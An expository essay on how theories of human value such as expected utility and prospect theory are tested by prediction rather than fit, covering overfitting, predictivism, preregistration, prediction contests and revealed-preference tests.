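# Testing theories of human value by their predictions

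## Theories of human value, and why fitting is not predicting

A theory of value is a formal account of what people value and how those values produce their choices. Economists, psychologists and neuroscientists have built many of them, and four families dominate the literature: expected utility, prospect theory, reinforcement-learning accounts and predictive-processing accounts. Researchers usually judge such a theory by how closely it matches choices people have already made. A close match is easier to get than it looks, and a theory that achieves one can still predict the next choice poorly.

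### Four accounts of what a value is

The four families share few definitions. *Cultural Incentive Learning* notes that words like "value", "reward" and "utility" mean different things in different disciplines, and even in rival theories within one discipline.

In expected utility theory, a person's values are a ranking of outcomes together with the distances between them, which are measured using gambles. A gamble is worth the average of its outcomes' utilities, weighted by their probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) illustrates this with three holidays. Someone likes Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam. If Bangkok is exactly as good to her as a lottery with a three-in-four chance of Cardiff and a one-in-four chance of Amsterdam, then Bangkok sits three quarters of the way up her scale from Amsterdam to Cardiff. These numbers apply only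 to her, so they can't be used to tell whether Cardiff delights her more than it delights her neighbour. The theory concerns choices between options whose outcomes and odds she knows or can estimate.

Prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979, attaches value to changes in wealth instead of to states of wealth. Kahneman and Tversky (1984) observed that people considering a $20 bet on a coin normally think about winning or losing $20, not about their total wealth after the bet. On this account, a person's values are her attitudes to gains and losses from a reference point, with losses counting for more. She also gives small probabilities too much weight and larger ones too little. Tversky and Kahneman (1992) set out the later "cumulative" version in *Advances in Prospect Theory*. The typical participant in their experiment would risk an even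 chance of losing $50 only if the possible win was at least about $101. The theory covers choices among gambles, including how those choices shift when an experimenter describes the same gamble differently. However, Tversky and Kahneman conceded that nobody had a formal theory of how people settle on a description.

In reinforcement-learning accounts, a person learns from experience: she acts, receives a reward, and revises her estimate of the action by some fraction of the reward prediction error, the difference between the reward received and the reward expected. Her values could be either the reward function, which attaches a number to each outcome, or the learned values, which are her estimates of how much reward each action will bring in the long run. Rigoli (2025), in *On the origin of the reward function*, uses the example of a chocolate bar in a fridge. The chocolate might have a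 reward of 10 and the fridge zero, because the fridge is only a means. These models apply most naturally to repeated choices with feedback, such as picking between two slot machines with unknown odds, and to the brain signals that accompany reward. Juechems and Summerfield, in *Where does value come from?*, grant that the framework has had wide success with such behaviour, but object that it doesn't explain where the rewards come from, since a programmer writes the reward function for an artificial agent but nobody writes one for an animal.

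Predictive-processing accounts drop reward as a separate ingredient. They hold that the brain reduces the mismatch between its predictions and its inputs, either by revising the predictions or by acting to make them come true. Friston, Adams and Montague (2012), in *What is value*, identify value with evidence, measured as the logarithm of the probability that a person's internal model of the world gives to what she senses. Prior beliefs about the states she will occupy take the place of reward. *Hierarchical Active Inference* defines the incentive value of a single outcome as the logarithm of its prior probability, and these "beliefs" need not be conscious. A thirsty person drinks, roughly, because her brain predicts a body that is not thirsty. The account extends to behaviour that the other three families handle awkwardly, such as where the eyes move next and why people seek information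 that earns them nothing. Friston and colleagues also show that prior beliefs can reproduce any optimal policy, meaning the best plan of action for a given reward. This generality is also a weakness, because an analyst who already knows the behaviour can look for prior beliefs to match it.

### Two models, one set of answers

None of these theories gives a number until someone sets its free parameters, the quantities that the theory leaves open. One example is how quickly extra money loses its appeal for a given person. Fitting means choosing the parameter values that bring the model as close as possible to the recorded choices. *Ghrelin decreases sensitivity to negative feedback and increases prediction-error related caudate activity*, a trial of the hunger hormone ghrelin, fitted eight variants of a reinforcement learning model and kept the one that best described the choices, with an allowance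 for the number of parameters. For each participant and session, that model needed a learning rate, separate sensitivities to reward and punishment, and a starting value.

Research on gambles often uses certainty equivalents as data. A certainty equivalent is the sure amount that a person finds as good as a gamble. Tversky and Kahneman inferred theirs from the choices of 25 graduate students, rather than asking them to name a price. A computer displayed a gamble next to seven sure amounts, and the student chose between the gamble and each amount. The student then did the same with a second list of more closely spaced amounts. The experimenters took the certainty equivalent to be the midpoint between the lowest amount the student accepted and the highest amount the student refused.

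Their published medians allow a small comparison that they did not run, between two models with one free parameter each. In the first, utility is a power of the prize, with each further dollar adding less utility than the last, and people take probabilities at face value. In the second, every dollar adds the same utility, but people distort probabilities along the curve that Tversky and Kahneman used. The comparison fits both models to only three gambles, each offering a 50% chance of winning a single prize of $50, $100 or $200.

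| Gamble (otherwise nothing) | Median answer | Curved utility | Bent probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% chance of $50 | $21 | $19 | $19 |
| 50% chance of $100 | $36 | $38 | $38 |
| 50% chance of $200 | $76 | $76 | $76 |
| 5% chance of $100 | $14 | $1.50 | $15 |
| 95% chance of $100 | $78 | $93 | $72 |

The models are indistinguishable on the three gambles used for fitting. Both value an even chance of winning at about 38% of the prize, so no statistic computed from those gambles could favour either one. On the 5% gamble, their values differ by a factor of ten, and the second model's is far closer to people's answers. That success is only partly a prediction, though, because Tversky and Kahneman chose the shape of their curve after seeing all their data, including the low-probability gambles.

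In *How persuasive is a good fit?*, the psychologists Roberts and Pashler make a related objection to treating a good fit as evidence. A good fit does not show what else the theory could have fitted, and the theory might have fitted any plausible result. This objection applies to prospect theory, which fits one set of 25 gambles almost completely. *How Flexible is that Functional Form?* (2020) points out that the fit may be this close because the theory's formula is flexible enough to mimic most patterns of answers.

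### Overfitting and cross-validation

Choices also contain noise. When Tversky and Kahneman put the same six gambles to the same students on different days, the two sets of certainty equivalents correlated at only 0.55 on average. A model with enough free parameters will fit this noise, which will not recur, so the extra parameters improve the match to old choices but worsen predictions of new ones. This is called overfitting. Even the basic parameters can be hard to estimate for one person. *How Many Mechanisms?* (2026) fitted cumulative prospect theory to individuals and found that for about 38% of them the estimated curvature of the value function was at or near the edge of its permitted range, where the curve becomes a straight line.

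The standard protection is cross-validation, in which the analyst fits the model on one part of the data and scores it on the rest. *Decision-Making under Combinatorial Risk* (2026) uses a single split, fitting on 80% of the data and testing on 20%. *Measuring the Completeness of Theories* (2019) uses tenfold cross-validation on certainty equivalents. The analyst divides the data into ten parts, fits the model on nine, predicts the tenth, and repeats until each part has been the test set once. In that test, cumulative prospect theory improved on a naive guess by more than expected utility did, but still fell well short of perfect prediction.

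Cross-validation catches a model that has fitted noise, but it doesn't address the problem in the table above. If Tversky and Kahneman had used only gambles with an even chance of one prize or nothing, the two models would have tied however many parts an analyst split the gambles into. A model that passes an out-of-sample test, on new observations of the same kind, may therefore still fail an out-of-domain test, on observations of a different kind.

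In *Assessing the Forecast Performance of Models of Choice* (2017), the economist Dale Stahl examined the lower hurdle using a 1994 experiment in which 80 people each made 100 choices between pairs of lotteries with prizes from £0 to £30. He compared expected utility with rank-dependent utility, which for gains is the same as cumulative prospect theory. Rank-dependent utility keeps the utilities and adds one or two parameters that bend the probabilities. With no bend, it is identical to expected utility, so it can never fit worse. Stahl fitted each model to each person's first 50 choices and used it to forecast the second 50. The scores below are log-likelihoods summed over all 80 people, and a score closer to zero is better.

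| Model | Parameters per person | Fit, first 50 choices | Forecast, second 50 choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | 3 | −1,575.8 | −1,719.9 |
| Rank-dependent, Quiggin's curve | 4 | −1,458.6 | −1,728.3 |
| Rank-dependent, Tversky and Kahneman's curve | 4 | −1,438.5 | −1,844.3 |
| Rank-dependent, two-parameter curve | 5 | −1,395.9 | −1,900.7 |

The ranking reverses completely. The first gap is only about 8 points over 4,000 forecasts, but the richest model loses by 181 points. An ordinary significance test would have favored that model over expected utility for 38 of the 80 people.

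Overfitting is one explanation. Another is that people chose differently in the second half, and there are signs of this too. Even under expected utility, the parameters estimated from the first 50 choices failed a statistical test on the second 50 for more than half of the participants. Low stakes may also have contributed. Only one of the hundred choices paid out, so Stahl estimates that picking the better lottery earned about a penny and a half on average.

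To separate the two explanations, Stahl simulated people whose preferences never change. When the simulated people followed expected utility, the richer models forecast worse at every sample size from 25 to 200 choices. More surprisingly, when the simulated people distorted probabilities, expected utility still forecast their choices better than the true model did if there were only 25 choices to learn from. The true model has more parameters to estimate, and at that sample size the estimation error reduces accuracy more than leaving out a parameter does.

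How much data the richer models need is less clear than Stahl suggests. With even odds on which theory is true, his figures favor expected utility on both of his scoring rules at 50 choices per person, and few laboratory experiments collect much more than that. Between 100 and 200 choices, the result depends on the rule. On log-likelihood, two of the three richer models are ahead at 100 choices and all three at 200. On the other rule, which checks forecast probabilities against observed frequencies, expected utility is ahead throughout. Stahl advises at least 200 choices per person and writes that expected utility wins on both rules at every size up to 200, but his log-likelihood figures contradict that claim.

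### What people choose, what they value and what they ought to value

A forecast that comes true is evidence about what people choose. Researchers often present it as evidence about what people value, and sometimes as guidance on what they ought to value. Both inferences depend on assumptions that forecasts do not provide.

The curved-utility model from the earlier table has a twin. In the twin, a dollar is always worth a dollar, and people shrink each probability by raising it to the power 1.4. For every gamble with a single prize and otherwise nothing, whatever the stakes and the odds, the twins give the same certainty equivalent. Yet one describes a person who cares less about the second hundred dollars than about the first, and the other describes a pessimist. A gamble with two prizes does separate them. For an even chance of $50 or $100 the first model gives $74 and the second $69. (The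 median answer in 1992 was $71, which helps neither side much.)

More varied gambles will not close every gap of this kind. A woman who walks past her favourite restaurant because she wrongly thinks it is closed has not revealed a distaste for the food, so an observer needs to know her beliefs as well as her choices. The observer also needs to know which options she considered. Aronowitz (2024), in *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities*, imagines Masha, who has given up religious observance but still plans lunch by asking herself "meat or dairy?". Her choice between the two may be secular, but the question reflects an older value that appears in neither the reward function nor the learned values. A model can also predict well while describing a mental process that nobody could be using. In *Decision-Making under Combinatorial Risk*, versions of prospect theory gave the best overall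 fit, but they require a calculation of the odds that people cannot carry out.

Some economists avoid the difficulty by defining preference as choice, or as a disposition to choose, which makes the second question the same as the first. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophers and decision theorists reject that definition and treat a preference as a judgement that explains the choice. On their view, a predictive test can only be evidence about people's values when combined with assumptions about their beliefs, the options they perceive and the errors they make. Value learning is the attempt to infer what people want from their behaviour or judgements so that a machine can act on it, and its software has to build in these assumptions. If they are wrong, the machine will act on aims that its users do not have, possibly in situations where nobody has yet observed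 their choices.

What people ought to value is a further question, and expected utility theory invites confusion because it has two uses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* treats it as a theory of how people should decide, and notes that classical economics often uses it as a theory of how they do. Evidence that people violate the theory counts against it only as a description of how they decide. The usual argument against circular preferences, for instance, is that someone who likes B at least as much as A, C at least as much as B, and yet A more than C will trade A for B and B for C, then pay to swap C for A. That argument would be just as strong if half the population had such preferences.

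Findings about choice bear on the normative question when a further premise connects the two. Economists commonly add the premise that a policy should be judged mainly by how well it satisfies people's preferences, and they assume that those preferences are stable and do not depend on context. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* describes the problem that arises when experiments undermine this assumption. If a person's choice between two options changes with how the options are described, the economist can no longer use the standard to decide which one to give her.

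## What counts as a real prediction, and how to fix it in advance

Each of those inferences starts from a forecast that came true, but some successes only look like forecasts. The earlier model with bent probabilities came close to people's answer on the 5% gamble, but the match was partly an accommodation, meaning that the model explained data Tversky and Kahneman had already used to shape its curve. If they had published the curve before collecting the answers, the equation and the answers might have been identical. Philosophers have argued since the nineteenth century over whether this difference in order should change our confidence in a theory. Their answers bear on what a researcher has to write down before running an experiment.

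### Does the order matter?

William Whewell argued that a theory that correctly predicts a surprising result cannot have done so by chance. John Stuart Mill replied that such successes impress "the ignorant vulgar" and that scientists should give them no special weight. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) calls Whewell's position predictivism, the view that evidence supports a theory more strongly when the theory predicted it.

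A coin example from the philosopher Patrick Maher shows why predictions made in advance can seem more credible. One person watches 99 tosses that form no visible pattern, recites them, and adds that the hundredth will land heads. Another writes down the same 100 results before the first toss and turns out to be right about the first 99. Both now have the same theory of the hundred tosses, but only the forecaster's prediction for the last one seems worth betting on, because 99 lucky guesses are so unlikely that she probably has a reliable method. In Marc Lange's version, the 99 tosses alternate strictly between tails and heads, and the person who only watched is about as credible as the forecaster. So in Maher's version, predicting in advance mattered only as evidence that something connected the tosses.

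Imre Lakatos applied the idea to whole research programmes. In his account, a programme has a hard core of claims that its supporters never give up and a protective belt of auxiliary assumptions that they adjust when predictions fail. A programme is progressive as long as its new versions keep predicting unexpected facts and some of those predictions succeed. It is degenerating when the adjustments only explain facts that are already known. Lakatos uses the word "stagnating" for this in a passage quoted by the astronomy blog Triton Station.

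Prospect theory's core might be that people value changes from a reference point and weight probabilities unevenly. The protective belt would then include the exact curve, the account of random error and the assumption about which reference point people adopt. A failed prediction doesn't show which part is wrong. The Psychonomic Society's *A case study on the challenges of theory testing in psychology* gives an everyday example in which coffee makes some people jittery, so on average they do worse at a game that researchers use to measure alertness. Many people would blame the game and still believe that coffee makes people alert. Lakatos would allow that, provided the revised theory then predicted something new.

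Lakatos, like Karl Popper before him, counted a fact as new only if nobody knew it when the theory appeared. The anomaly in Mercury's orbit was not new by that rule, because astronomers knew about it well before Einstein explained it with general relativity, yet physicists still took it as strong support for his theory. Elie Zahar proposed a different criterion, which John Worrall developed, that a fact counts as a prediction if the theorist did not use it to build the theory. Mercury's anomaly counts under this criterion because Einstein had not used it to build general relativity.

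This criterion oddly makes evidence depend on the theorist's biography. Choi, in *Preregistration and Predictivism*, retells Alan Musgrave's puzzle about two scientists who arrive at the same theory, one using data sets P and Q and the other using P alone. Q then supports the theory only for the second scientist. Worrall's mature answer is that the test is whether anyone *needed* the fact to fix some part of the theory that was otherwise open, not whether a theorist actually used it. The wave theory of light, for example, leaves the wavelength of sodium light open, and the bright and dark fringes from a two-slit experiment settle it. Those fringes support a particular wavelength for anyone who already accepts that light is a wave, but they do not support the wave theory itself. Worrall calls this conditional confirmation. If the same wavelength then gives the right result for a one-slit experiment,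 the wave theory gains support too. In *Prediction and accommodation revisited*, Worrall explicitly denies that the time order of theory and evidence matters.

His distinction has an uncomfortable consequence for theories of value. If we use a woman's choices to estimate the curvature of her utility function, they show how curved it is if she has one, but they aren't evidence that she has one.

### A worked example

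Worrall's point also follows from a short calculation. Suppose researchers are about to offer people a new gamble, and the median certainty equivalent could fall into any of ten price bands. A rigid theory with no free parameters gives band four a probability of 0.8 and spreads the other 0.2 evenly over the remaining nine. A flexible theory has one parameter with ten equally likely settings, each of which gives a different band a probability of 0.8 and spreads the rest evenly. Suppose also that each theory, considered separately, starts with a probability of 20%, and that if it is false, every band has a probability of 0.1.

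The answer falls in band four. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds on a theory by the probability of the result if the theory is true, divided by its probability if the theory is false. For the rigid theory that ratio is 0.8 / 0.1, or 8, so odds of 1 to 4 become 2 to 1. For the flexible theory, the probability of band four is the average over the ten settings, 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.022 = 0.1, so the ratio is 1 and the odds do not change.

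| | Before | After band four | After band seven |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rigid theory | 20% | 67% | 5% |
| Flexible theory, all settings | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Flexible theory, setting four | 2% | 16% | 0.4% |

An analyst who now fits the flexible theory will choose setting four. The fitted version gives the observed result a probability of 0.8, as the rigid theory did, so no measure of fit can distinguish them. The bottom row illustrates Worrall's conditional confirmation, in which the evidence favours one setting over the others but leaves the theory's probability unchanged. Real theories are rarely this flexible. If the theory had slightly favoured band four, giving it a probability of 0.12, the theory's own probability would have risen from 20% to 23%.

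Because the calculation contains no dates, Colin Howson concluded that timing is logically irrelevant, and John Maynard Keynes had already called the special virtue of prediction "altogether imaginary". On their account, theories that people propose before seeing the data usually have some independent support, and predictivists mistake the effect of this support for an effect of timing. Howson also showed that it would be absurd to ban using the same data to build and support a hypothesis. Someone who draws many tickets from an urn, replacing each one, and finds that 30% are black can conclude that about 30% of the tickets in the urn are black. She built this hypothesis entirely from the data, yet the data support it very well, as long as she has good reason to believe the draws were random.

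Howson is right about the logic, but the calculation needs inputs that an outsider often can't check, such as whether the rigid theory really had no adjustable parts, or how many versions its author tried and threw away. A dated record is evidence about these inputs.

### Overfitting and severity

Hitchcock and Sober (2004), in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, suggest that accommodation is a bad method only when it fails to guard against fitting noise. They imagine two scientists with the same data. Penny Predictor built her theory on one part and predicted the rest accurately, while Annie Accommodator built hers on all of it. If a reader can see both theories and score them for fit and simplicity, knowing how each was built adds nothing. Otherwise, Penny's success is a reason to think that she did not overfit.

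Akaike's score estimates how well a model will predict new data. It is the log-likelihood of the model's best fit minus the number of adjustable parameters. Stahl's lottery experiment is a warning against relying on it. Expected utility, with three parameters for each of 80 people, has 240 points subtracted and scores −1,815.8 on the first 50 choices. The three richer models have 320 or 400 points subtracted and still score between −1,758.5 and −1,795.9. Expected utility therefore ranks last of the four on Akaike's score, yet it went on to forecast best. The formula assumes plenty of data and a stable source, and Stahl's experiment may have lacked both. Parameter counts are an uncertain guide in machine learning too. *What is overfitting* (2021) discusses models that match noisy data exactly and can still generalise.

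Deborah Mayo focuses on how severe the test is. A hypothesis passes a severe test if it would probably have failed had it been false. Her example of harmless accommodation is a class's average exam score. A teacher computes the average from the scores, so the hypothesis "the average is x" is bound to fit them, but it could hardly have fitted if it were false. Her example of harmful accommodation is a study that compared a long list of infant experiences, such as weaning and toilet training, with later traits such as nail-biting. With so many pairs, some strong correlations would have turned up even if no real connection existed. The same problem arises when a researcher tries twenty probability curves and publishes only the best, because severity depends on the whole search, including the nineteen unpublished curves.

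To judge a good fit, Roberts and Pashler want a reader to know what the theory rules out, how variable the data are, and what else could plausibly have happened. Suppose people are asked what they would pay for a 2% chance of $100. If each extra dollar matters less to them than the last, expected utility theory rules out any price above $2, whereas a model with a free weight for every probability rules out almost nothing. Economists now measure how much a theory rules out by fitting it to invented data. Now suppose a theory predicts $6 and the median answer is $5. If another group of the same size could easily have given a median of $2 or $12, the result has barely tested the prediction. Finally, a theory that rules out paying $110 for a chance of $100 gains no support when nobody does so, because nobody was ever going to.

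Roberts and Pashler found no theory that was supported mainly by good fits to data and led to demonstrable progress. Vanpaemel (2020), in *Strong theory testing using the prior predictive and the data prior*, takes from their paper the standard that a strong test is one the theory might plausibly have failed.

### What to write down

A preregistration is a time-stamped plan that researchers usually file in a public repository before they run a study. For a model of choice, the plan has to be exact enough for a stranger to compute the predictions and score them. The table gives a hypothetical plan for testing cumulative prospect theory on one new gamble, a 2% chance of $100, though a real plan would cover many gambles.

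| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Equations | x dollars have value x^a; a probability p has weight p^c / (p^c + (1 − p)^c)^(1/c); a gamble's worth is weight times value |
| Parameter values | a = 0.88 and c = 0.61, Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 medians, with no refitting; predicted price $5.76 |
| Exclusions | Only participants who, more than twice, refuse a sure amount after accepting a smaller one |
| Score | Distance in dollars between the predicted price and the median certainty equivalent of 200 people |
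| Rival models | Plain averaging ($2.00); the curved-utility model from the earlier comparison ($0.42) |
| Failure | A median of $2.00 or less counts against the overweighting of small probabilities; a higher median more than $2 from $5.76 counts only against these parameter values |

Researchers who want to estimate the parameters afresh can register a fitting rule instead of the values. The rule must name the choices they will fit, the estimation method and its settings. *Preregistration in diverse contexts* (Crüwell and Evans, 2021) lists these among the decisions that can change a result. It recommends using the word "only" throughout, because a plan that permits one analysis doesn't exclude others. Exclusions need particular care in modelling, where researchers may drop single trials as well as whole participants. The order matters because dropping some trials first can change whether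 a participant meets the inclusion rule.

*Robust modeling in cognitive science* (Lee, Criss and colleagues, 2019) compares the models to the players in a game and the scoring measure to its rules. A researcher who can add models after seeing the data may include a weak rival to make the favourite look better, or a model that the data suggested. Changing the measure is just as effective a way to favour one model. In an invented example, the paper scores two models on the same ten data points. The model with five parameters does better on correlation (0.95 against 0.90) and log-likelihood, while the model with one parameter does better on root mean square error (0.14 against 0.15) and Akaike's criterion. A researcher who chose the measure after seeing these scores could report either model as the winner.

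The entry for failure is the hardest to write. Lee and colleagues illustrate this with the Allais paradox, a pair of problems in which expected utility requires a person to choose the safe option both times or the risky option both times. Some people in any group will choose one of each. A defender of the theory can attribute these mixed answers to mistakes, and unless the plan states how common mistakes should be, no number of mixed answers will count against the theory. Lee and colleagues therefore ask researchers to separate core assumptions from ancillary ones in advance. Crüwell and Evans warn that otherwise researchers can reclassify a core assumption as ancillary as soon as it performs badly. The two thresholds in the table are there to fix in advance what counts as failure.

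Every such model is arguably false in detail, so a large enough sample will always reject it. *Ok, I reread that classic paper by Paul Meehl* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, includes prospect theory among the "gross oversimplifications" that serve as guides to thinking and that nobody expects to fit reality. It therefore makes sense to register a tolerance and some rival theories, so that the test can show whether the theory is closer to the truth than the alternatives. The registration still needs to define what would count as failure.

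Simulation can show whether the plan would work. *Why I like preregistration* (2025), from the same blog, recommends writing out a complete model of how the data arise and checking that the proposed analysis can recover the model's parameters from simulated data. If simulated people with c = 0.61 produce estimates anywhere between 0.4 and 0.9, the experiment cannot test that value, even if the researcher preregisters it.

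Few people specify a prediction fully without being prompted. *Exploring pre-registration for predictive modeling* describes a small trial in which the organisers had to remind several participants to be specific about metrics and data transformations. When the organisers asked participants what they would have tried if their test scores had been disappointing, three of the six described steps that could have spoiled the test unless fully reported, such as retuning the model and going back to the test data.

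### Preregistration and its critics

*Preregistration is hard, and worthwhile* (Nosek et al., 2019) argues that a preregistered plan separates what researchers intended from what they thought of later, which makes the uncertainty in their findings easier to judge. The evidence that preregistration works is thinner than its popularity suggests. Choi's review cites studies that found frequent departures from registered plans, most often in sampling and statistical analysis. It also cites an estimate that close to half of the preregistrations on one large repository remain unpublished. A prominent 2023 paper credited preregistration and related practices with producing highly replicable findings, but the journal retracted it after critics pointed out, among other things, that this claim had not been preregistered.

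Szollosi and colleagues (2020), in *Is Preregistration Worthwhile?*, reject both the strong claim that preregistration repairs statistical tests and the weaker claim that it prompts people to think harder about their theories. They argue that how much a test can reveal depends on how well the statistical model maps onto the theory, and that preregistration does not improve a poor mapping. Their objection applies most strongly to verbal hypotheses, from which a researcher can derive several different tests. Theories of value come with equations, so much of the mapping is explicit, but the equations can leave some assumptions open. For example, researchers cannot derive a price from prospect theory until they choose a reference point.

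MacEachern and Van Zandt (2019), in *Preregistration of Modeling Exercises May Not Be Useful*, reply to Lee and colleagues. They argue that building a model is subjective and exploratory, and that preregistration would lead researchers to explore less, and less creatively. They consider "under-modeling", applying black-box methods without looking closely at the data, as serious a problem as fitting noise. Instead of preregistration, they would require researchers to publish raw data and code.

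The two camps are closer than that exchange suggests, because neither asks researchers to preregister model development. Lee and colleagues accept that development is iterative and propose a running log instead of a plan. Crüwell and Evans reserve preregistration for later stages, such as comparing finished models. The camps disagree over whether data and code are enough at those later stages. Mayo's argument is a reason to think they aren't, because published code need not include the versions its author abandoned. But Crüwell and Evans would accept code that researchers post *before* the analysis as a minimal preregistration.

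Dellsén (2021), in *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation over Prediction*, raises a different worry. Someone who has publicly predicted a result has a motive to manipulate the data until it appears, while someone still looking for a hypothesis can accept the data as they are. Choi answers that registering the analysis leaves less room for this. That seems right for selective analysis, but a plan alone won't stop anyone from inventing data.

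### Reviewers, opponents and contests

Registered reports reduce the motive itself, because reviewers assess the plan before the researchers collect any data and the journal commits to publishing whatever the result. Lee and colleagues propose a version for models, in which researchers submit the models, the analysis and if possible the code at the first stage. Reviewers can then improve the design while it is still easy to change, but can't demand extra models once the results are in. Choi finds the evidence for registered reports more convincing than the evidence for preregistration alone. Two comparisons found fewer positive results in registered reports than in ordinary papers. If the format did not reduce flexible analysis or selective publication, the size of the gap would imply that more than 90% of the hypotheses tested in ordinary studies are true and that those studies have a better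 than 90% chance of detecting each effect. Other research contradicts both figures. The format's weakness is that a reviewer who dislikes a theory's assumptions can stop the experiment as well as the paper.

In an adversarial collaboration, supporters of rival theories design an experiment together and agree beforehand on what each theory predicts, often with a neutral arbiter. Kahneman published one in 2001 on a well-known error in judging probabilities, with Ralph Hertwig as his opponent and Barbara Mellers as the arbiter. An opponent has a reason to catch a vague failure criterion that a friendly reviewer would let through, and people find it harder to disown a test they helped design. But the method works only when both theories have active defenders who are willing to work together. The two sides may also agree on the experiment and still disagree about what the results mean, as Kahneman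 and Hertwig did.

Open prediction contests don't require agreement. The organisers define a space of choice problems, draw a random sample from it, run an experiment and publish the results. Anyone can then use those results to build and submit a model. The organisers draw a second sample of problems, run a second experiment, and rank the models by a score fixed in advance, such as the mean squared distance between predicted and observed choice rates. The second set of choices doesn't exist when entries close, so nobody can have used it to build a model. This satisfies both Popper's criterion and Zahar's. The entrants, rather than one author, choose which models compete.

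Contests are expensive to run, and the winner may be a model that nobody understands. The organisers' choice of problems can also favour one kind of theory. And because both samples come from the same space, a contest is an out-of-sample test and doesn't show whether the winner would pass an out-of-domain test.

### A contest as a condition of publication

In *On the Cost of Conforming to Reviewers' Expectations* (September 2026), the decision researchers Erev, Tarabeih and Barkan propose a way to encourage more prediction contests. When a submitted paper refines an existing model, they suggest, editors should also have the option of "acceptance conditional on the organization of an appropriate prediction competition". The authors would be guaranteed publication of their paper as the first part of a registered report. In return, they would run an open contest in which other researchers try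 to beat their model on the same prediction tasks.

The argument starts from a game in which, each round, a player chooses between a safe gamble, which pays 7 or 1, and a risky one, which pays 20 or 0. Two other players, who stand in for reviewers, make the same choice. If all three choose the same gamble, the player has an even chance of the higher payoff; otherwise, the player gets the lower one. It is stable for everyone to choose the risky gamble or for everyone to choose the safe one, because a player who switches alone is certain to get the lower payoff of the other gamble. The risky outcome is worth 10 points on average and the safe one only 4. Erev and colleagues used three different learning models to simulate players who know none of this and learn only from their own payoffs. Under all three models, the chance of winning the top payoff fell sharply when the number of players rose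 from one to three, and a little further at ten.

There is also some evidence from people. In an earlier experiment that Erev and colleagues describe, participants chose repeatedly between two keys, one of which was better for the first 60 trials and worse for the last 40. Some played alone, and others played in groups of three that fined anyone who disagreed with the majority. In the first 60 trials, the groups chose the better key 79% of the time, compared with 63% for people playing alone. After the change, the groups chose the key that was now better 37% of the time, compared with 54% for people playing alone.

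Erev and colleagues think that peer review has a similar structure. Researchers can safely work within their reviewers' assumptions, or try others, which usually fail but occasionally bring large rewards. They cite research showing that reviewers favour papers that cite them and that risky projects are less likely to keep their funding. Their main example is the study of risky choice itself. They argue that for more than 70 years it has relied mostly on models in which people believe the stated odds and weigh each option separately, yet the best entries in two recent contests were based on different assumptions.

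In a second version of the game, a contest, players collect their points only if nobody outscores them, so the only stable outcome is for everyone to take the risky gamble. In the simulations, the share of rounds in which at least one player wins 20 rises with the number of players. Part of that rise comes simply from having more draws. If everyone takes the risky gamble and the draws are independent, the chance that at least one player wins 20 is 50% with one player and 87.5% with three. The measure is still reasonable for science, which needs only one good theory, but it makes the contrast with the first game look larger than the change in behaviour alone would.

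Applying the game's results to journals relies on analogy. The simulated players learn from points, and the fixed penalty for disagreeing with a reviewer is an assumption. Erev and colleagues concede that taking risks is not always best, since many unconventional assumptions prove unproductive. They also acknowledge that predicting accurately is not the same as understanding. To reward both, they propose a companion contest in which entrants describe their model on one page and independent judges use that page to anticipate the model's predictions.

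The strongest reason for caution comes from their own field. Citations of the original prospect theory papers kept rising after the first contest's results appeared in 2017. Erev and colleagues attribute this to the effort of learning new methods, and compare it to a man who never learns to touch-type because his old way of typing works well enough. If that is the cause, more contests may produce better models that few people adopt. The proposal also leaves the editor to decide which contest is "appropriate". Which theory wins can depend on the choice of problems, so this could let reviewers' assumptions back in. Authors with a guaranteed publication also have little incentive to choose problems on which their own model might lose.

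## Measuring what a theory rules out and how much it predicts

A model can fail a test on a given problem only if it rules out some of the things people might do there, and the more it rules out, the more easily it can fail. Economists first measured how much behaviour is ruled out by the claim that people maximise some utility function, and later did the same for theories with explicit formulas. Testers also need to measure how close a model's predictions came to what people did, and how close any prediction could have come.

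### Can purchases refute utility maximisation?

Purchases can refute the claim that people maximise utility, even if its defender picks the utility function after seeing the choices. Suppose a woman spends $12 a week on apples and coffee. One week apples cost $1 and coffees $2, and she buys 2 apples and 5 coffees. The next week the prices swap, and she buys 5 apples and 2 coffees. Each bundle cost $12 when she bought it and would have cost $9 in the other week, so each week she turned down the other bundle although it was $3 cheaper. If more is always better, no utility function can account for both purchases.

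The generalised axiom of revealed preference forbids loops like this of any length. When a shopper buys a bundle, they reveal a preference for it over every bundle that would have cost no more at the time. These preferences form chains, and the axiom requires that if a chain leads from bundle A down to bundle B, the shopper never bought B when A would have cost less.

Afriat's theorem, which the economist Sydney Afriat published in 1967, makes this a complete test. A finite list of purchases satisfies the axiom exactly when some utility function in which more is better would have produced all of them. The theorem replaces the search for a function with a search for two numbers per purchase, a utility U and a positive value λ for an extra dollar. For every pair of purchases i and j, the numbers must satisfy

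U_i ≤ U_j + λ_j × (cost of bundle i at the prices of j − amount spent on j).

In the example, this gives U₂ ≤ U₁ − 3λ₁ and U₁ ≤ U₂ − 3λ₂. Adding the two inequalities gives 0 ≤ −3(λ₁ + λ₂), which is impossible. Afriat also proposed an efficiency index to measure the size of a violation. The index is the largest fraction of the budget at which the contradiction disappears. Here it is 0.75, because the rejected bundle cost $9 out of $12.

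Passing the test may mean very little. In 1987 the economist Stephen Bronars proposed measuring the test's power by checking how often people who choose at random would fail it. Suppose a shopper splits the $12 at random each week, with every split equally likely. The two budget lines cross at 4 apples and 4 coffees, so her choices form a loop only if she buys fewer than 4 apples in the week when apples are cheap and fewer than 4 coffees in the week when coffee is cheap. Each has a probability of one third, so only one random shopper in nine would fail, and the power is 11%. Ten purchases at each set of prices would raise it to 97%. If only her income had changed and the prices had stayed the same, the power would be zero, because she could not violate the axiom however she spent the money.

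### From hit rates to restrictiveness

In 1991, Reinhard Selten combined the two considerations in a measure of predictive success, m = r − a, where r is the share of real observations that fit the theory and a is the share of all possible observations that would have fitted it. If 95% of real shoppers pass the two-week test, the score is only 0.95 − 0.89 = 0.06. If 80% pass the version with twenty purchases, the score is higher, at 0.80 − 0.03 = 0.77, although more people failed. A theory scores zero if it allows every possible observation or none.

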